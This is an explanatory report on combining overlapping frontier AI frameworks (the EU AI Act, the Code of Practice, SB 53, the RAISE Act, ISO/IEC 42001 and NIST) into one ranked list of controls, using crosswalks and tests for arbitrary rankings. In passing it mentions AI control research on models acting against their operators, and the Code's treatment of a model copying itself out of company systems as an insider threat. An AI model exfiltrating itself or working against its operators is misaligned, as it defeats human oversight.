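# Merging overlapping AI safety frameworks into one ordering of controls

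## The rules a frontier AI developer has to satisfy

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, legislators, standards bodies and the companies themselves have written a growing number of rules for managing the risks of these models. Many of these rules overlap. They say a developer should test its models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. But their definitions and penalties differ, and a developer that works in several markets has to follow many of them at once. The obvious remedy is to merge them into one list of safety measures, with the most urgent first.

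Several sets of rules apply to a developer that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train its newest model, earned more than $500 million last year, and sells the model in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. Its customers include European hospitals and banks. In December 2026, the company has to comply with the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and its own published safety policy, which SB 53 makes enforceable. It has probably also signed the EU Code of Practice. Its lawyers are already preparing for New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Some customers will want a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or evidence that the company follows the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the company itself sells software that sorts medical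 scans or scores loan applicants, it will have to meet further EU duties when they take effect.

A *framework* is any document that tells an AI developer how to manage risk, whether a law such as SB 53, a code, a standard or a company policy. A *requirement* is one thing that a framework asks for, in that framework's own words. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe publicly how it prevents unauthorised changes to its model weights and unauthorised transfers of them (weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what a model does). A *control* is one thing a developer does to meet one or more requirements, such as encrypting those weights. Encryption would also help meet the EU Code's requirement of security against outside thieves and disloyal staff, and merging frameworks is useful because it identifies controls that serve more than one of them. Controls in this sense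 are separate from the research field called "AI control", which studies how to get safe work out of a model that may be acting against its operators.

The state laws call a company's own policy a "frontier AI framework", and the EU Code calls it a "safety and security framework". These terms can cause confusion, and "company safety policy" is a clearer name for both.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, maintains a summary, last updated in July 2026, of the American and European laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the EU dates after the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that postponed part of the Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the legal status and subject matter of the voluntary standards. The rules below are current as of December 2026.

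| Framework | Legal force | What it regulates | Who enforces it | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Voluntary in origin, binding through SB 53 | The developer's handling of its own models | The company itself; California's Attorney General | 1 January 2026 (in California) |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding law | A model | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
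| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act | A model and its developer's procedures | The AI Office, through the Act | Same dates as the Act |
| California SB 53 | Binding law | A developer, on account of its models | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding law, not yet in effect | As in California | Attorney General; the Department of Financial Services receives reports | 1 January 2027 |
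| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law, not yet in effect | As in California, plus the auditors | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027; policy and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | An organisation | Accredited certification bodies | December 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | An organisation's risk management | Nobody | January 2023 |
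| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Binding law, duties postponed | A system's use | Mainly national authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices | Binding law, duties postponed | A system's use, as part of a product | Mainly national authorities | 2 August 2028 |

### Rules for models and their developers

Company safety policies began as voluntary promises. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which include a pledge to withhold any model whose risks are unacceptable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their policies and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR. A company that promises more than any legislature required therefore takes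 on an extra legal duty.

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep documentation on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The threshold for these extra duties is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the Californian one, though the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

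These duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In the same note, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, which included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for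 more detail on how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since.

A developer that runs its own chatbot has further duties under the Act. Since August it has had to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and the AI Office also enforces that rule when the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

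These requirements are broad, and the EU Code of Practice supplies the detail. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts to help companies comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a safety policy, sends it to the AI Office, and submits a report on each such model before placing it on the EU market. It also sets a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders, and the Code counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider. The signatory brings in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as an existing one or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined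 to sign. A company that declines must still demonstrate compliance with the Act through other means.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must publish their safety policy, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must also describe how they protect model weights, and the law penalises any departure from that description, but it doesn't set a required level of protection.

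*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. It argues that they should design the practices and disclose the evidence, and that public bodies should check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That may well be right as policy, but it leaves the choice of controls, and therefore their order, largely to the company, so the statute does not supply a ranking.

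New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies and risks as California's SB 53 but requires a more detailed policy and faster incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 is also close to SB 53, but it requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this duty as the first of its kind in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. METR reads the audit as purely procedural, checking whether the company wrote, published and followed its policy but not whether its models are safe. From January 2027, a large developer must also have a disclosure statement on file before it may operate a frontier model in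 Illinois, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day without one.

No federal statute on frontier models overrides these three laws. The Trump administration wants one that would displace state rules it considers cumbersome, and in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. CSIS notes that the draft repeats the main duties of the state laws and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The American rows of the table may therefore become outdated.

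### Standards, and rules for particular uses

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI work. A company that adopts it sets up an AI management system, which consists of policies, responsibilities, audits and corrections. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies certify the management system, typically for three years with an audit every year, and companies face pressure from customers and contracts to get certified. The certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Dhiman calls inferring compliance from certification "a category error with liability consequences", since a well-run organisation can still put a non-compliant system on the market. Under the Act, European harmonised standards will create a presumption of conformity, but only after the EU has adopted them.

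The NIST framework is looser still, with no certification or inspections. It arranges risk management under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), and a 2024 companion document on generative AI adds twelve risk areas with more than 200 suggested actions. Its influence comes through government agencies and procurement. Colorado's first AI Act also recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

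Sector rules depend on what a system is used for. Dhiman gives two examples that fit the developer's customers. One is a system that reads medical images and decides which cases a radiologist should see first. It is a medical device, so EU product-safety law already applies to it, and the AI Act will add high-risk requirements such as human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. The other is credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for both. The National Law Review warns companies against reading this as a broad pause, and preparation has continued. The Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental-rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete.

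A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it provides a system or deploys one, so a developer that only supplies a model to a bank is in a different position from one that sells the bank a finished scoring tool. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose and hardly at all on measured harm. A scoring tool can therefore do well in every test the NIST framework would suggest and still be high-risk in law. Dhiman sensibly advises recording the test results and the legal classification side by side and never averaging them, which suggests that there are limits to how far the frameworks can be merged.

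### What nine frameworks share

CSIS compared nine of these documents as of June 2026. Six are American state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, a Michigan bill and a Massachusetts bill that have not passed, and California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. The comparison did not cover ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or the sector rules.

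Four obligations appear in all nine. The developer must

- have a safety and security policy and put it into practice,
- assess the risks of its model,
- take measures to reduce those risks, and
- publish the policy, possibly in redacted or summary form.

Security measures and whistleblower protections are the next most common requirements. Only Anthropic's proposal lacks security measures, and only the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act lack whistleblower protections. The frameworks agree less on other requirements. Illinois and Michigan require outside review, the EU Code requires it with exceptions, and California, New York and Massachusetts require the developer only to disclose whether it used any. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from 24 hours to 15 days.

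The four common obligations differ in their details, most clearly on publication. SB 53 requires a large developer to put its policy on its website. Under the EU Code, by METR's account, a company must send its policy to the AI Office but publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSIS counts both as transparency, but a compliance officer would treat them as separate tasks.

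The agreement is also weak evidence that the rules are right, because it does not reflect nine independent judgements. CSIS attributes the convergence to overlap among the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The same few companies commented on every draft, and once SB 53 had passed, the New York and Massachusetts texts moved quickly towards it.

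The differences that CSIS found concern scope, and there are four of them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. Illinois and Michigan also impose duties on outside auditors, and SB 1047 would have extended them to operators of computing clusters.

*Which models count.* The threshold is 10²⁶ operations plus the revenue test in California and New York, and 10²⁵ operations in the EU. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two. The count of three is probably too low, since METR lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that the state laws govern, and neither made any of those models. A model between the two thresholds can be subject to the full EU duties but none under California's law.

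Every American bill covers the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Most add loss of control over the AI. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

American and European rules differ in how severe an outcome they cover. The current American texts define the risks a developer must plan for using thresholds of more than 50 or 100 casualties, or over $1 billion in damage. CSIS contrasts these with the European definition of a "serious incident", which includes the death of one person, serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The difference is real but somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because the European definition determines what a developer must report afterwards, and SB 53's own reporting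 rule also covers a death or injury from loss of control, with no minimum number of victims.

So the developer in the example can safely assume that it needs a policy, a risk assessment, some safeguards and something to publish. It still has to work out whether one set of tests will satisfy both the EU and California, which rule to follow if two conflict, and whether to spend next month's budget on securing its model weights or on testing whether its models could help someone build biological weapons. Can the company combine everything these documents require into one ordered list of actions, and give a reason for each action's place in it?

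## What a control ordering is and when a choice in it is arbitrary

A *control ordering* ranks controls by precedence, importance or sequence. *Precedence* is which duty prevails when two conflict, *importance* is how much a control reduces risk, and *sequence* is the order in which the company puts controls in place. A lawyer needs a ranking by precedence when the company cannot obey two rules at once, but rarely otherwise. Whoever divides the safety budget needs a ranking by importance, and a project manager needs one by sequence.

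Ordering controls by time, legal force or risk reduction can give very different results for the same control. Publishing the company safety policy, for example, comes early in time. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a signatory must finalise its policy within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk condition, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Publication also ranks high in law because SB 53 requires it, so the company can't drop it to suit a customer's contract or a voluntary standard. But publication does little by itself to reduce risk. It doesn't stop a thief from copying model weights, and it helps indirectly, by letting outsiders read the policy and hold the company to it.

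Securing the weights is nearly the opposite case. It matters a great deal because a thief who has the weights can remove most of the developer's other safeguards. Yet the Code lets a company introduce security measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow, and SB 53 doesn't specify the level of protection.

Whole frameworks can change places in the same way. Dhiman suggests that organisations start with the ISO/IEC 42001 management system, use the NIST functions to handle risk, and treat the AI Act's obligations as the binding minimum. Organisations would then adopt the voluntary standard first, even though the Act ranks first in legal authority. This advice is coherent as long as nobody mistakes the sequence for a ranking of authority.

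### Priority signals in the texts

If frameworks ranked their own requirements, a company could start from those rankings and try to combine them. Read closely, the EU Code and ISO/IEC 42001 offer little evidence of such a ranking. In principle, legal force could indicate precedence, penalties and risk tiers could indicate importance, and deadlines could indicate sequence. Words such as "shall" and "should" might separate essential requirements from optional ones.

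Legal force helps compare whole documents. The AI Act ranks above the Code, for instance, and according to the European Commission's *AI Act Documents*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But legal force does not rank the Act against SB 53, since both are binding, or rank the duties within either of them.

Penalties are too coarse to be a good guide to risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model provider faces the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for breaching its main duties under the Act as for failing to hand over a document the Commission requested. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, shows other tiers, with fines of up to 7% for prohibited practices and up to 1% for giving national authorities misleading information. A model provider that misleads the Commission can be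 fined up to 3%, so the maximum for similar conduct depends on who gives the information and who receives it.

Deadlines constrain sequence, but they are a misleading guide to importance. A signatory of the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The breach must be reported sooner than the death, even though the death matters more. The shorter deadlines plausibly reflect how quickly the authorities would have to act to limit the damage.

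Legislators also move deadlines for reasons unrelated to risk. The Digital Omnibus delayed the credit-scoring duties by sixteen months, partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Dhiman describes the kinds of demands the Act makes as stable but their timing as volatile, which is a good reason to keep dates in a separate column of any merged list.

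The Code's risk tiers look more promising, because a company has to describe which safeguards it would need at each tier, but they do not rank the safeguards within a tier by importance. The tiers mark the point at which a company needs stronger safeguards. Each signatory defines its own tiers, mainly by what its model can do, so two companies can draw them differently while both follow the Code.

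The wording of the frameworks helps least in ordering controls. Almost every measure in the Code uses the same form, "Signatories will". ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall" for its requirements, which separates them from the explanatory notes but does not rank them. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the full text of the standard, states that the order of the requirements reflects neither their importance nor the order in which to implement them. An organisation that adopts the standard sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and writes a *statement of applicability*, which documents the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Those justifications may not give a reason to put one control ahead of another.

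The Code puts some steps in order. A signatory identifies its risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The sequence makes sense because a signatory can't analyse a risk it hasn't identified. The Code also has a rule of precedence, under which a signatory must give the AI Office its model report without redactions unless national security laws that bind the signatory require them. The Code includes the principle that effort should be proportionate to risk, but it doesn't rank controls by importance. When a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must implement "safety and/or security mitigations", and it decides which to use.

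The Commission has since had to supply priorities separately. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers what providers should prioritise when they implement the Code, but only for Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers related law, the purpose of each measure and best practice in other safety-critical industries. It gives implementation priorities for each of the commitment's three measures and a detailed checklist for one of them. Much of this work would have been unnecessary if the Code had ranked these duties itself. The report is also evidence that people can give reasons for priorities that a text lacks. Its task was fairly easy because all three measures concern the internal running of a company,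 whereas comparing a board risk committee with encrypted weights would be much harder.

A developer therefore has to look outside the frameworks to judge how important each control is, and the obvious source is expert opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Incident reporting and sharing security information had the broadest support, and 70 to 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that they would be effective. But when each expert chose the ten measures that would work best in combination, almost two-thirds included outside audits before release, and some measures ranked higher or lower than they had individually. The importance of a control therefore depends partly on what else the company is doing.

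These figures also show how many experts think a measure works, not how much risk it removes. The researchers told participants to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised. Only 8% of participants came from industry. Publishing a safety policy was not among the 27 measures, so the survey can't be used to place it in an ordering.

Rankings of risks don't fill the gap either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in which participants rated how responsible different actors are for addressing each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all of them. Ratings that make a developer responsible for almost everything give it little help in deciding where to begin.

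### When a choice is arbitrary

Whoever merges the frameworks therefore has to make choices that the frameworks leave open. A choice is *arbitrary* when it changes the order of the controls and there is no reason to prefer it to the alternative. Choosing a font for the list isn't arbitrary in this sense, because it doesn't affect the order. Putting weight security above output filtering does affect the order, but it isn't arbitrary if there is a reason for it.

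A reason for placing one control above another has to fit what the ordering ranks. A January deadline is a reason to start a control early, but it is not evidence that the control reduces risk. A duty's statutory basis is relevant to which duty takes precedence, but it does not make the control more effective.

A *judgement* can be uncertain and disputed by competent people without being arbitrary. Suppose a security chief ranks weight security first because theft of the weights would defeat the other safeguards. A colleague might reply that the model is no more capable than one anybody can download, and the Code exempts such models from its security commitment. They disagree, but each has given a reason that evidence could support or undermine.

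An ordering is a *convention* when people need a shared scheme but any scheme would do. For example, a company may number its controls alphabetically so that staff can find them. This is harmless until someone cuts controls from the bottom of the list to save money, because a control's name then determines whether it is kept.

A coin toss can also be legitimate. If two controls are equally urgent and the team can start only one this week, tossing a coin saves time and favours neither. The company has a reason to toss the coin even though it has no reason to prefer either result, and if it says that it tossed a coin, it does not claim to have found a difference between the controls. The toss becomes a problem when the company lists the controls as "priority 1" and "priority 2" in its register and forgets that a coin toss decided the order.

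Many choices of this kind are never visible to outsiders. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders could then ask for the reasons, though a company can disclose a choice it has no reason for.

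Five tests can expose an arbitrary choice in a method for ordering controls. Each test alters something that should not matter and checks whether the order changes.

1. **Rename a framework.** A spreadsheet that breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the frameworks will put "SB 53" after "NIST" and "California SB 53" before it. They are the same law.
2. **Copy a framework.** Suppose another state enacts SB 53 word for word. A method that counts how many frameworks require each control now favours everything in SB 53 a little more. The copy does add a second possible fine, so it may properly change an estimate of legal exposure, but it doesn't make any control work better.
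3. **Split a requirement in two.** The Code has seven measures on the model report and one on safety mitigations. Counting measures gives the report seven times the weight of the safeguards, while counting commitments makes them equal. The difference comes from how the drafters divided the text.
4. **Add an unrelated control.** If the company adds a rule about labelling AI-generated images, testing for biological-weapons risks should not overtake weight security. (Decision analysts call such a swap a rank reversal.) A related control is another matter, since it may do part of another control's work.
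5. **Rescale the scores.** Moving from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 4 should leave the order alone.

Renumbering the scale can change the order even when the risks stay the same. A common method is to score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, multiply the two scores, and deal with the highest product first. Suppose theft of the weights scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and a harmful chatbot answer scores 2 for both. The products are 5 and 4, so theft comes first. If the company subtracts one from every score, so that the scale runs from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the chatbot answer comes first.

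The problem does not arise if the numbers are real quantities. A probability multiplied by a loss in euros is an expected loss, and converting every loss into dollars at the same rate does not change the order. The Code allows estimates given as labels, such as "moderate", or as ranges of percentages and euros. Real quantities are better for this purpose, but only if the company has evidence for them, because an invented probability also passes the rescaling test.

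Passing all five tests is therefore not enough, since an alphabetical list of controls passes them all and is worthless as a ranking of importance. Failing a test is more informative because it shows that something other than the merits of the controls has affected the order. The method's designer then has to give a reason for that influence or change the method.

### The argument in four premises

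The case for one merged ordering depends on four premises, each of which has to hold without an arbitrary choice.

1. People can tell when requirements from different frameworks call for the same control.
2. A company can meet all the matched requirements together.
3. People can compare the priority of any two of the resulting controls.
4. Some method combines those comparisons into a single ranking.

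If all four hold, a company can merge its frameworks into one ordered list and defend every position on it.

Matching would fail if two careful readers linked the same requirements differently and nothing in the texts or their purposes could settle which links were right. This is a real risk because the frameworks regulate different things. Dhiman describes the mapping between them as many-to-many, meaning that one control may meet several requirements and one requirement may need several controls.

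A company could not comply with two requirements at once if meeting one meant breaking the other, as when one law demands a disclosure that another forbids. It would then need a rule for which requirement takes precedence, and the premise would hold only if there were a reason for that rule. Differences in strictness are less of a problem, provided the stricter requirement includes everything in the looser one.

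Two controls could not be compared if they protected against harms with no common measure. For example, one might slightly reduce the chance of a mass-casualty attack while the other prevents many cases of unfair discrimination. A company can assign weights to these harms, but it needs a reason for the weights it chooses. Comparison is also difficult if the frameworks provide no priorities to compare, and the Code and ISO/IEC 42001 provide almost no priorities based on importance.

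Combining rankings could fail even if every framework or expert supplied a sensible one. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The practical questions are whether the rankings of real controls produce such problems, and whether there is a good reason to accept a method that breaks one of the conditions.

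A single case that requires an arbitrary choice disproves the claim that a company can merge *everything* without one, but the rest of the merge may still work. The premises on matching and joint compliance are enough for an unordered merged list, which would already save duplicated work. If only some comparisons hold, the company can keep those and leave the other pairs unranked, which gives a partial order. The answer may also differ between the three orderings. Sequence often follows from which tasks depend on which, so comparisons of sequence may hold even when comparisons of importance don't.

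## When two requirements call for the same control

A company that wants a single list of controls first has to find out which requirements the same control can meet. The usual tool is a *crosswalk*, a table that links the requirements of one framework to those of another. Crosswalks are common in cybersecurity, where NIST runs a public catalogue of them, and practitioners now make them for AI as well. Many record only that two requirements are related, so a reader who assumes the requirements are the same may wrongly conclude that a company that meets one also meets the other.

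### Making a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for building a crosswalk between documents. The mapper starts by writing down who will use the crosswalk, what they want to learn from it, which kinds of requirement it compares, in which direction it runs, and how complete it should be. For example, a compliance officer who wants to know how far the company's SB 53 policy already satisfies the EU Code needs a crosswalk from SB 53 to the Code. The reverse direction is for finding out how much of SB 53 a signatory of the Code has already met, which has a different answer. The mapper favours the strongest direct links, because a table that also includes every weak connection is of little use.

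The mapper then decides how much detail to record about each link. A plain crosswalk records only that two requirements are related. For example, it might link the Code's security goal to SB 53's duty to describe how the company protects its model weights, so that someone working on one knows to read the other.

A *supportive* mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. Encrypting stored weights is an "example of" how to pursue the Code's security goal, since other ways exist. Describing how the weights are protected is "integral to" the policy that SB 53 requires, because the policy is incomplete without it. Identifying a risk "precedes" analysing it, which helps when ordering controls. Two requirements can also be identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, contrary (as when one law requires a disclosure that another forbids) or unrelated.

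A *set-theory* mapping treats each requirement as a set of demands and compares the sets. The requirements in this table are invented.

| A compared with B | Requirement A | Requirement B | What compliance proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Encrypt stored model weights | Keep model weights encrypted in storage | Meeting either one meets the other |
| Subset | Test for help with biological weapons | Test for help with biological and chemical weapons | Meeting B meets A |
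| Superset | Test for help with biological and chemical weapons | Test for help with biological weapons | Meeting A meets B |
| Intersects with | Test for help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Test for help with biological and chemical weapons | Meeting one meets part of the other |
| No relationship | Encrypt stored model weights | Protect whistleblowers | Neither helps with the other |

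The mapper must also choose whether to compare the requirements' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out, and this choice can change the relationship between them. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST requirements on digital identities that differ only in the order of a few words and in whether they say "users" or "individuals". A comparison of wording finds that they merely intersect, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. Similarly, a comparison of wording would miss that California's "frontier AI framework" and Europe's "safety and security framework" are both company safety policies. The purpose of the crosswalk can justify the choice. For example, someone who wants to avoid duplicate work should compare results.

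Finally, the mapper compares the pairs and writes down a reason for each link. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample and having other experts review it, to limit the effect of one person's bias.

The mapper partly decides how close two requirements must be to count as equal. *RegDivergence-101* (2026), a benchmark that compares American and European drug regulation, counts two rules as agreeing only if they have the same force ("must" versus "should"), threshold and scope, though the wording may differ. Few pairs of frontier AI rules would meet this strict definition, because their reporting deadlines and training thresholds differ so much.

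### What a chain of links proves

Equality is symmetric, so if A equals B, then B equals A. It is also transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. If every link in a crosswalk were an equality, the requirements would fall into separate groups, and the company could assign one control to each group.

A subset link between two requirements proves compliance in only one direction. In *UGAF-ITS*, which covers AI in transport systems, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) combine the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Article 10 of the Act, which governs the data behind high-risk systems, is more detailed than the data controls in the ISO standard, and they judge that any implementation that satisfies Article 10 also satisfies those controls. But a company that follows the ISO data controls can't infer that it complies with Article 10.

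The two crosswalks use "subset" in opposite directions. Scarfone and colleagues compare what the requirements contain, whereas Butt and colleagues compare the ways of satisfying them. A stricter requirement contains more demands, which leaves fewer ways to satisfy it. The ISO data controls are therefore a subset of Article 10 in the NIST sense used by Scarfone and colleagues, while Article 10 is a subset of the ISO controls in Butt and colleagues' sense. Anyone who combines the crosswalks without noticing this will be wrong about which requirement, when met, proves that the other is met.

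Combining crosswalks saves a lot of work. Mapping every pair of ten frameworks directly would take 45 crosswalks. Mapping nine of the frameworks to the tenth takes only nine, and the mapper can try to derive the other 36 by following links through the shared framework. The conclusions the mapper can draw from such a chain depend on the kinds of link in it.

| First link | Second link | What follows about A and C |
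|---|---|---|
| A equals B | B equals C | A equals C |
| B contains A | C contains B | C contains A |
| A contains B | C contains B | They share at least B |
| B contains A | B contains C | Nothing |
| A intersects B | B intersects C | Nothing |

The last row matters most because partial overlap is common. Suppose A requires tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, B requires tests for cyberattacks and manipulation, and C requires tests for manipulation and discrimination. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have no test in common.

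The public crosswalk between the NIST AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same problem, because it lists related clauses for each item of the NIST framework without describing the relationship. It uses the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider and cautions that a listing implies neither endorsement nor comprehensive coverage.

The table that NIST hosts links both Govern 1.3 and Govern 1.4 to clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 of the ISO standard. It also links Govern 1.3 to clause 6.1.1 and Govern 1.4 to clause 8.3. Govern 1.3 is about deciding how much risk management an organisation needs, given its tolerance for risk, while Govern 1.4 is about establishing the risk management process through transparent policies. A company could decide how much risk management it needs without writing a transparent policy, so the shared clauses don't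 make the two requirements the same. Seven other items in the NIST framework also link to 6.1.2, which covers AI risk assessment, including one on recovering from a previously unknown risk.

Other chains connect requirements that have even less in common. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Both link to B.5.5, the standard's guidance on assessing societal impacts, but a bias test does not measure electricity use. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, and Govern 3.1 calls for decisions informed by a diverse team. Both link to guidance on human resources.

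The table also contains mistakes. It lists B.3.2 under two different titles and Govern 5.2 twice, with different links each time. It is still useful for finding related passages, but it can't support a claim of compliance.

NIST's online catalogue can generate chained links automatically. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes requirements linked this way as only potentially related, and recommends the links as a starting point for a person's own analysis. It adds that even when two requirements have an "equal" relationship, implementing one doesn't necessarily mean complying with the other.

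Two requirements can each be mapped as "equal" to a third without being equal to each other. One explanation is that NIST's definition of "equal" allows requirements that are "the same, although not necessarily identical", and small differences can add up along a chain. One mapper might treat "within 30 days" as equal to "within a month", and another might treat "within a month" as equal to "within 31 days". A company that files its report on day 31 would meet the 31-day rule but break the 30-day rule.

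### Counting coverage

People who make crosswalks often report *coverage*, the share of one framework's requirements that have a match in another. Like any count of requirements, it depends on how someone divides the text, so it can change even when the company's duties and controls stay the same. Suppose a framework has ten requirements and eight have a match, for 80% coverage. If an editor splits one of the matched requirements into five, coverage rises to 12 out of 14, or 86%. Splitting an unmatched requirement into five instead lowers it to 8 out of 14, or 57%.

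The number of controls in a merged list depends on how similar obligations must be before they are merged. Butt and colleagues merge two obligations only if they concern the same object, such as a dataset, and require the same action on it. Checking data quality and checking for bias both concern the dataset, but they are different actions, so they become separate controls. This rule reduces 154 obligations to 12 controls. The researchers get eight controls if they ignore the action and merge everything that concerns the same area of governance, and 36 if they merge only within each framework.

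The paper acknowledges that its structural measures give no reason to prefer twelve controls to eight. It uses twelve because the longer list separates activities that have different owners or happen at different stages of a system's life, such as assessing a risk and treating it. The choice therefore isn't arbitrary, but a small company where one team both assesses and treats risks could reasonably use the list of eight.

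Their coverage figure also gives a binding duty under the AI Act the same weight as a voluntary NIST suggestion, and it counts matches regardless of their quality, so it does not measure the degree of compliance.

### Differences that mapping can't remove

Dhiman argues that even after a careful crosswalk, the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 still differ in legal status, in what they regulate and in their concept of risk. These differences affect what a company can do with a match, though crosswalks tend to present them as differences of vocabulary.

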